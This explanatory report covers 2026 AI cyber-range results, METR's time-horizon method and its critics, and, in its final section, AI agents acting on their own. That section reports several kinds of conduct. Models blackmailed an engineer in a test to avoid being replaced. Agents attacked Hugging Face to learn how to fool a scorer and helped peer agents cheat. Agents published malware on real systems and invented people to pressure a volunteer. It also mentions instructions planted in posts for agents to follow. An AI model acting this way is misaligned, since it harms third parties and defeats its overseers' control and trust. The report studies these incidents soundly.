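OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Unlike Anthropic in April, it made the model broadly available and restricted only its most advanced security abilities. In tests with prompts designed to get round the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate filters, which may block requests that the model fails to refuse. Anthropic moved in a similar direction in October, when it replaced its single group of Mythos users with three levels of access for security professionals.

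Meanwhile, AISI had been building a range without the weaknesses that made its April result hard to interpret. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no intentional way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate therefore starts at about 74%. The equivalent interval for Mythos Preview in April, on an easier range, was about 7% to 65%. The five hours in the headline refers to Astra's fastest run. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, which is still cheap for an attack on a company. In May, Reuters had listed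 Mythos's computing requirements among the limits on who could use it.

AISI's own staff, who had spent five months designing and building Zero Energy, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Like the forecasters who predicted Cybench scores, they knew the subject well but underestimated the models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original security research of a kind AISI hadn't seen before.

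The December result removes one of the two main reservations from April, because the Astra models beat a well-protected network, whereas Mythos Preview had beaten a weakly defended one. But Zero Energy still had no human defence team, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Peter Haigh of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could avoid a capable security team. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, no model had successfully attacked a fully protected target.

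Haigh also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so a company could be wrong to dismiss the result because the network was artificial. The NCSC told organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, made that advice part of the headline. The NCSC recommended mostly familiar measures, such as fixing flaws faster and disconnecting old systems. It took the new capability seriously but focused on repairs, which brought the official response closer to the practitioners' view than it had been in April.

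The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that the world had reached a "tipping point" with AI. By then, separate AI-assisted attacks had affected the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These incidents make the threat harder to dismiss. But "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a better-written phishing email to a largely autonomous break-in. Nobody can tell how much of the capability in AISI's tests has reached criminals unless they know which models the attackers used and what the attackers could have done without them.

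## Long autonomous tasks and the METR chart

AISI judged its simulated break-ins partly by how long they would take a skilled person, and METR uses the same measure for AI agents in general. It plots each new model's time horizon against its release date. A reporter who visited METR for The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* found that researchers and Wall Street investors were studying the chart for signs that progress was slowing or speeding up. He thought it might be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart was holding up the global stock market.

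### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, each of which comes with a program that marks the result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of them. It involves writing code that matches payments and avoids duplicates when the payments arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average. Other tasks take a person a few seconds. The current set, which METR calls Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR computes the horizon as follows:

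1. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can.
2. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, this is $(1 \times 2 \times 4)^{1/3} = 2$ hours. One very slow person affects it less than an ordinary average.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
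4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and uses an expert's estimate instead.

The curve is a logistic one. If $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, then

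$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success, the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80%, the odds are four to one and the left-hand side is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the 80% horizon is $2^{(\alpha-1.39)/\beta}$, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

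### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR (2026) recalculated its earlier values in January 2026, after adding longer tasks. The table adds the two main results since then.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
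| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | none that METR considers reliable |

In March, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January values may differ somewhat from those on the current chart. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also warned on the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, so METR has few tasks that can distinguish a model with a 16-hour horizon from one with a 40-hour horizon.

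The exact values also depend on the tasks and the harness. When METR ran its older tasks in a new harness, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and with the newer tasks in the same harness it was about 120. In a note for METR on the chart's limitations, one of its main authors says he has "no idea" whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last record holder.

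The growth rate is better established, but it depends on the starting date. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (with an interval of 107 to 161), and since 2024 every 89 days. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest. Some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks, because on the older set the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

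### What one curve implies

METR estimates the early Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, these two points determine the whole curve. Sixteen hours is 5.16 times as long as 3 hours 6 minutes, or 2.37 doublings, and the log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between the two points, so $\beta = 1.39/2.37 \approx 0.585$.

A one-hour task is four doublings shorter than a 16-hour one, so its log-odds of success are $4 \times 0.585 = 2.34$, or a 91% chance. A 99% chance requires log-odds of 4.60, which corresponds to a task 7.85 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about four minutes.

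| Time a person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

These figures are only illustrative, because 16 hours is a lower bound and METR's tasks can't support an estimate of the 99% horizon. The note on limitations estimates that measuring it would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors in the instructions or marking made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to conclude that the agent's 99% horizon was zero.

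The formula can also make a better model look worse. Suppose Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were really 24 hours and its 80% horizon stayed the same. The curve would be flatter, and the 99% point would drop from four minutes to under two, even though the model had improved on long tasks and got no worse at short ones. Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a record horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. METR's curve has only two parameters, so METR can't fit its two ends separately, and better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% figure.

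A 50% success rate can be an average of tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would solve 87.5% of the tasks on average. But if the model always fails a third of the tasks, retrying can't solve more than two thirds.

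### Common misreadings

Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes her in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026) and argues that the chart lost precision as it became a meme.

The hours in a 16-hour time horizon are human working time, but many people think they mean that the model can work alone for 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks that they complete. The 30 hours that Claude Fable 5.2 spent on Fermat's Last Theorem aren't a time horizon, because they measure the model's working time. METR also doesn't add up the hours of separate tasks. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work.

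Even specialists describe the measure loosely. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* first defines the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, then correctly explains the fitted curve. That definition is loose because a model usually completes some tasks longer than its horizon and fails some shorter ones.

News reports have also simplified the trend. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. On the curve above, doubling the horizon from 8 to 16 hours raises the success rate on one-hour tasks from 85% to 91%. This cuts failures by about 40%, which is a useful improvement but one that few people would call twice as good.

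Doubling the time horizon doesn't halve the work left for people. METR notes that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take longer. METR also notes that some jobs require a success rate of 98% or more.

Thompson's first "myth" is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. METR tests agents mainly on software, and the same method can give very different results in other areas. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) relays a comparison with chess, in which a similar analysis would have given computers horizons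 of hours or days in the early 1990s, even though they could not have done a day's office work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other areas, such as self-driving, and found similar exponential trends starting from different levels, although much of the data was less reliable. This suggests that AI is improving outside programming too, but it also means that no single time horizon describes AI as a whole.

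### Why the trend gives no date for general AI

People began using the chart to predict when AI would reach future capabilities as soon as it appeared in 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that many had taken it to confirm that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. METR itself had extrapolated only that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, on software tasks in about 2030.

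That prediction now looks too late. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, agents would reach 167 hours in early 2028 at the pace of 2019 to 2025, or in early 2027 at the pace since 2024. But a month of well-specified programming is very different from a month of work in most jobs. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take a person months involve working with others. It also isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. The agent might get the feedback an employee would get over three years, or none, and METR has no tasks that would settle the question.

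Todd makes the best case for reading more into the trend. He accepts that agents that could handle hour-long tasks automated so little because most valuable work is ill-defined, depends on context and takes days or weeks. He expects agents to automate more if they learn to complete projects lasting several weeks. His argument depends on agents learning to deal with vague goals and other people as they learn to handle longer tasks, which METR's results can't confirm.

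Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos result in May 2026, compares people who extrapolate the trend to someone who sees a baby double its weight in a few months and expects it to weigh a trillion pounds by college. Chips, energy or the supply of automatically checkable tasks could all limit progress. This is a good argument against extending the line indefinitely, but it gives no reason to expect progress to slow next year, and sceptics who assumed it would slow soon after 2025 were wrong. People who do extend the line also disagree about the result. In one well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing one assumption about how growth speeds up moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

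### Disputes over the human times

The most detailed criticism of the chart concerns the people METR timed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that it is hard to say whether the chart shows anything of substance. METR recruited most of its testers through its employees' professional networks. The original chart used only about three successful attempts for each task in the main set. METR also paid testers by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. It offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task received one.

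Witkin's strongest evidence comes from METR. When METR tested models on real problems from its own software, its engineers solved the problems 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors it had hired. If that difference applied to every task, Mythos Preview's 16 hours would be between about 50 minutes and 3 hours 12 minutes for someone who already knew the software.

METR accepts most of this but interprets it differently. It says its times represent a new employee or a freelance contractor, not someone familiar with the project, and that they are probably longer than an expert would need. It also stresses the trend over any particular value. If every human time were too long by the same factor, all the horizons would shrink by that factor and the doubling time wouldn't change. Correcting for a factor of 5 to 18 would delay any milestone by between seven months and a little over two years, depending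 on which doubling time continues.

Hourly pay may not have worked the way Witkin thinks. According to Ho, the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks they expected to pay more. About half of the attempts at one-hour tasks failed. METR ignores failed attempts when it sets a task's length, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after three hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than that.

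*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis published in late November, tested how much such choices matter. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. AI wrote practically all the code, so the analysis needs independent checking, but the result supports METR's claim that the trend is much more certain than the individual values.

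Witkin's better objection is that the errors may differ between short and long tasks. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. If all the tasks of eight hours or more really took half as long as METR thinks, Mythos Preview's horizon would be 8 hours instead of 16, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, from about 14 months earlier, would hardly change. The horizon would then have doubled three times between the two models instead of four, or every 4.7 months instead of every 3.5. Growth would still be fast, but the recent acceleration would look much smaller. Tom Cunningham of METR has also raised this possibility, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out a related problem, that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

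Task length is also a poor measure of difficulty for some short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one could therefore take much less real improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. One reason may be that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Nguyen and Fithian's revised curve predicted success better than METR's, but they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

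Witkin also found that about a third of the task families he could check had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. This could inflate the results, perhaps more for newer models. Recalculating the trend without those tasks would show how much they affect it.

### Artificial tasks and real work

Marcus's main complaint is that success half the time is a low bar. When forecasters worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, he replied that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, since the model's time horizon at that success rate, 3 hours 6 minutes, is well within the range of METR's tasks. At 95%, METR would have too few tasks, the same problem that prevents it from estimating 99%. METR's published 80% trend also rises at a similar rate, so requiring a higher success rate lowers the line without making it much flatter.

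It is harder to know how well the results apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic marking, rarely penalize a single mistake, and never involve negotiating with anyone. For its original paper, METR rated tasks by messiness, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline. But the newest model in that comparison was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figure is little help in judging the agents of late 2026.

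More recently, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The type of work mattered as much as its length, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

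Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He estimates that the METR trend would put the newest models at nearly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure. He concludes that the chart badly misleads people about what AI can do at work.

The comparison exaggerates the gap if OpenAI's times refer to its own researchers, who know their projects well. Multiplying 16 minutes by METR's factor of 5 to 18 gives between 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes. That range includes Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes but not nine hours, so familiarity could explain most of the gap, though probably not all of it.

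Naam also thinks the gap is growing, because the 80% figure at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. Progress on the longer tasks looks faster. With the slope from the Mythos example, the rise in their success rate from 23% to 46% over seven months equals about 1.8 doublings, or one every four months, which is close to METR's recent trend. This calculation is rough, and OpenAI estimated the success rates itself. The two findings could both be correct if agents are improving quickly on work they used to fail but only slowly becoming more reliable on short jobs.

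METR has since tried to measure less tidy work, and on 20 November it published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings support the critics' view that results on automatically marked tasks don't carry over fully to other work, although two kinds of task can't represent all work that requires judgement.

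### What chatbot users could learn from the chart

No survey seems to have measured how seeing the chart changes people's beliefs. The chart shows progress that chatbot users rarely see. Between 2023 and 2026, agents went from programming tasks that take a person a few minutes to tasks that take at least two working days. Forecasters who had METR's figures still underestimated growth in 2026, so people who follow the chart don't always overestimate progress.

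The new mistakes come from applying the number too widely. Suppose a manager who knows only chatbots gives an agent a 20% chance of completing a one-hour programming task and a 5% chance of completing an eight-hour one. If the Mythos curve is right, the actual chances are 91% and 64%, so her estimates are 71 and 59 points too low. She then reads that AI can do 16-hour tasks and raises both estimates to 100%, which is 9 points too high for the short task and 36 too high for the long one. She may also start to expect the agent to plan a conference, for which her original 20% could have been closer to the truth.

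Some executives seem to have made a similar leap. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that company heads have radically changed their strategies because AI might eventually replace entire departments. But the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do, and an average over 228 tasks doesn't show which tasks an agent will fail. People are bad at guessing this too. In an online challenge that Ho cites, the typical participant predicted GPT-4's successes less accurately than someone who answered "50%" every time.

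Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the success rate at every task length alongside the horizon. The manager would then see 91% for one-hour tasks and 64% for eight-hour tasks, which is more useful to her than "16 hours". She would still have to find out whether her own work resembles METR's tasks, which she could do by giving an agent twenty jobs her staff have already finished and comparing the results.

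## Self-directed behaviour in tests and incidents

In its tasks, METR gives an agent a goal and lets it choose how to reach it. An agent that works for hours makes hundreds of these choices without asking anyone, so in one sense it "acts on its own" all the time. Journalists use the same phrase for an agent that breaks into a company's computers, and film-makers use it for a machine that turns on its makers.

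### What "acting on its own" can mean

The owner of an online shop asks an agent to fix the tax calculation before a sale starts at noon. The agent decides on its own to look in the refund code and to run the tests twice. The owner would expect a competent employee to do the same.

The agent then discovers it doesn't have permission to change the live shop. If it finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to finish the repair by noon, it is still working towards the owner's goal but has gone beyond the scope she allowed. If it finishes the repair and then hides copies of itself on the shop's computers so that nobody can switch it off, it is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

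People who have only used a chatbot rarely see a model choose a series of steps, because they choose the steps themselves. Science fiction, which some of Pew's respondents named as their first association with AI, has many machines with goals of their own. Most of what happened in 2026 was closer to an agent taking a password to finish an ordinary job on time, and neither chatbot use nor science fiction helps people much in imagining that.

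It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour what its goal was. An agent assigned a repair, for example, might hide a copy of itself because it expects someone to switch it off before the repair is done, in which case the hiding serves the owner's goal. Researchers try to identify the goal by reading the reasoning that models write before they act, but disagree about how well this text reflects what produced the action.

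### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of how 16 models behaved in invented workplace dilemmas. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known dilemma. A model with access to a fictional company's emails learned that the company was about to replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It could accept being replaced or threaten to expose him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most models took actions that led to a fictional executive's death.

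Anthropic's researchers said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other options. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". Nolan reported these caveats, but well below a headline that included the 96% figure. The headline of Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* could easily suggest that an ordinary chatbot might act against a rude customer, but Anthropic had tested models acting as agents inside a company.

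The 96% is the share of runs in which a model chose blackmail once it was in that situation. How often agents would blackmail people in ordinary use also depends on how often they get into such situations. If that happens in one job in a million, 100 million jobs would lead to about 100 such situations and 96 blackmail attempts. If it happens in one job in a billion, there would probably be none. The study provides no evidence on which rate is closer to the truth.

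The strongest criticism came a month later from 12 researchers at AISI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with people's intentions, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee signed and found that the trainers had been prompting it without realising.

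Summerfield and colleagues thought the blackmail scenario might have prompted the models in a similar way, since it closed off other solutions and put them under heavy pressure. They also argued that a frightening story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better may waver between the two, and nobody will worry. If the conflicting instructions are to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, the same wavering looks like self-preservation. Models can play many roles, so playing a dangerous character convincingly doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous in other settings.

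This is a good objection to treating 96% as a forecast, and Summerfield and colleagues said they weren't dismissing the risk. But a contrived test can still be useful, as crash tests are for cars. This one showed that the models could work out how to use the affair as leverage, and that their safety training didn't reliably stop them. The comparison with an actor is also less reassuring once a model has access to a real company's email, because a blackmail threat harms its victim just as much if the model is playing a part.

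Anthropic's later explanation partly supports the critics. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company traces the behaviour to its models' training text, including fiction that portrays AI as deceptive and determined to survive. The stories that shape people's expectations of AI may therefore also have shaped its behaviour. However, the newspaper also reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a situation was real, which is hard to explain if they were only playing along with an obvious test.

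### Moltbook and the problem of human prompting

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, debated their own consciousness and declared humanity obsolete. Axios wrote in *No humans needed* (2026), "It's not science fiction. It's happening right now". Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control. Karpathy called it the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently.

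The security company Wiz soon found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to distinguish an AI agent from a person running a script. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, described the site as "mostly just a hall of mirrors". But someone who sets up 88 agents may leave them to post without instructions on what to say, so the ratio doesn't show whether people or agents decided what the posts said.

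In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell from the timing of agents' posts whether the agents were acting autonomously or under human influence. The software that ran most of the agents woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person could tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours scores about 0.18, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as signs of human influence.

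Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were in between. Li traced six themes that spread widely, including the religion and the hostility to humans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. After a security breach shut the site for 44 hours, the share of posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. Li took this as further evidence that people were behind those posts.

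Timing is only an indirect clue, however, because a person can dictate posts that go out on schedule, and an agent left alone can post irregularly if its computer keeps crashing. Li found no association between an agent's timing and wording that might suggest a human prompt. The shutdown is also weaker confirmation than Li claims, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether human-operated agents or those on automatic schedules came back first. The evidence is enough to reject the early claim that no humans were involved, but not to say how many posts the agents produced by themselves.

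*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) instead assumed that Moltbook was a society without human involvement, so it attributed everything on the site to agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the agents rarely argued with each other, and concluded that their instructions explained the site's dynamics better than their underlying capability did.

Karpathy soon became more critical. Big Technology reports that he called Moltbook "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such agents on their own computers, although he still thought a network of them was "uncharted territory". Marcus had warned about OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents, before Wiz published its findings. People had given the agents access to passwords and files, and a stranger could plant instructions in a post for them to follow. This danger was real however clever the agents were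 and whoever wrote the posts, and readers who dismissed Moltbook as fake could easily have missed it.

### Three disclosures in one summer

The incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence than Moltbook because investigators had records of what the agents did. All three happened during cyber tests, in which testers had told the models to attack something and switched off some of the usual safeguards.

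| Disclosed by | What the tests involved | How many overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Tens of thousands of agents | About 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 runs, which the company reviewed afterwards | 6 runs, which affected three organisations |
| AISI, August | 122 runs | 10 runs, with 19 unsanctioned actions |

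Early reports suggested that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face to look for test answers. Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July that the agents might not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found a different main motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents had already worked out how to get the required answers by cheating, but wrongly expected the scorer to reject them. Contrary to Fortune's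 suggestion, the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of the task.

Most of this behaviour resembles that of the shop agent that takes a password, on a far larger scale. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help others cheat, and nobody had given them that goal. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers". This is speculation, but models trained to be helpful may have treated requests from other agents like requests from users. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to infer motives largely from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report.

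OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular. In four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that the internet might be real, and that publishing the software would then be wrong, but reasoned that the internet wasn't real. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

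Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said its models "broke out" of an isolated environment, although Anthropic says none of them deliberately tried to escape. Anthropic's account fits the details better, since the internet connection was open by mistake. But the company is judging its own product, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published the account.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which the institute deliberately allowed internet access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a project volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

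### What the counts can show

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5's rate would be about 10% to 36%. They weren't, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. AISI had also set up the task incorrectly in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. However, agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

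Anthropic's figure is about one run in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. Most of this gap probably comes from differences between the tests, since every agent in AISI's test had internet access. Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, not those in which it reached the internet and left everything alone. Readers therefore can't tell whether Claude went too far every time it had the opportunity or only in a minority of cases.

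If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, the 700 that took part in the Hugging Face attack were about 1% to 4% of them. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. An agent's chance of taking part therefore depended heavily on whether it had found the others, and a single figure for the models' propensity to attack would hide this.

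All three incidents are strong evidence of capability because the agents really did these things. They also show some models will overstep without anyone telling them to, at least on difficult tests with safeguards off, but they provide almost no evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI makes the same point about its own results and says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

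### How companies and experts responded

OpenAI's explanation changed over the summer. In July it said the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", which suggests they pursued their assigned task too zealously. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company now considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security, and had traced the behaviour back to May.

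Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has a commercial interest in that distinction, but the facts partly support it, because its models had false information about where they were. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model recognised that a company was real and continued. Anthropic also conceded that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about where it was.

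AISI's publications changed more. In 2025 its researchers complained that evidence of scheming relied on anecdotes and invented scenarios. In August 2026 the institute wrote that goal-directed deception had been "largely theoretical" until recently, and that it had now clearly seen such deception in the real world. The two publications may not represent the same people's views, and they don't contradict each other. The incident report follows some of the earlier advice by giving the number of runs and their conditions. AISI also admitted to misjudgements. It had thought the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and had been slow to reconsider as models improved. It had also thought it unnecessary to tell models with safety training not to deceive real people.

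Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, assumed before she started that a few agents were stealing answers. She wrote afterwards that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. She and her colleagues had studied over a thousand transcripts, so her change of view carries more weight than most, although she was already worried about AI escaping human control.

Others saw the AISI incident as confirming what they already thought. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) used it as another example of what he had called "genie behavior", after stories in which a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. This is compatible with his doubts about Mythos Preview, because such models could be dangerous when given loosely worded tasks even if Anthropic exaggerated its model's skill at finding flaws.

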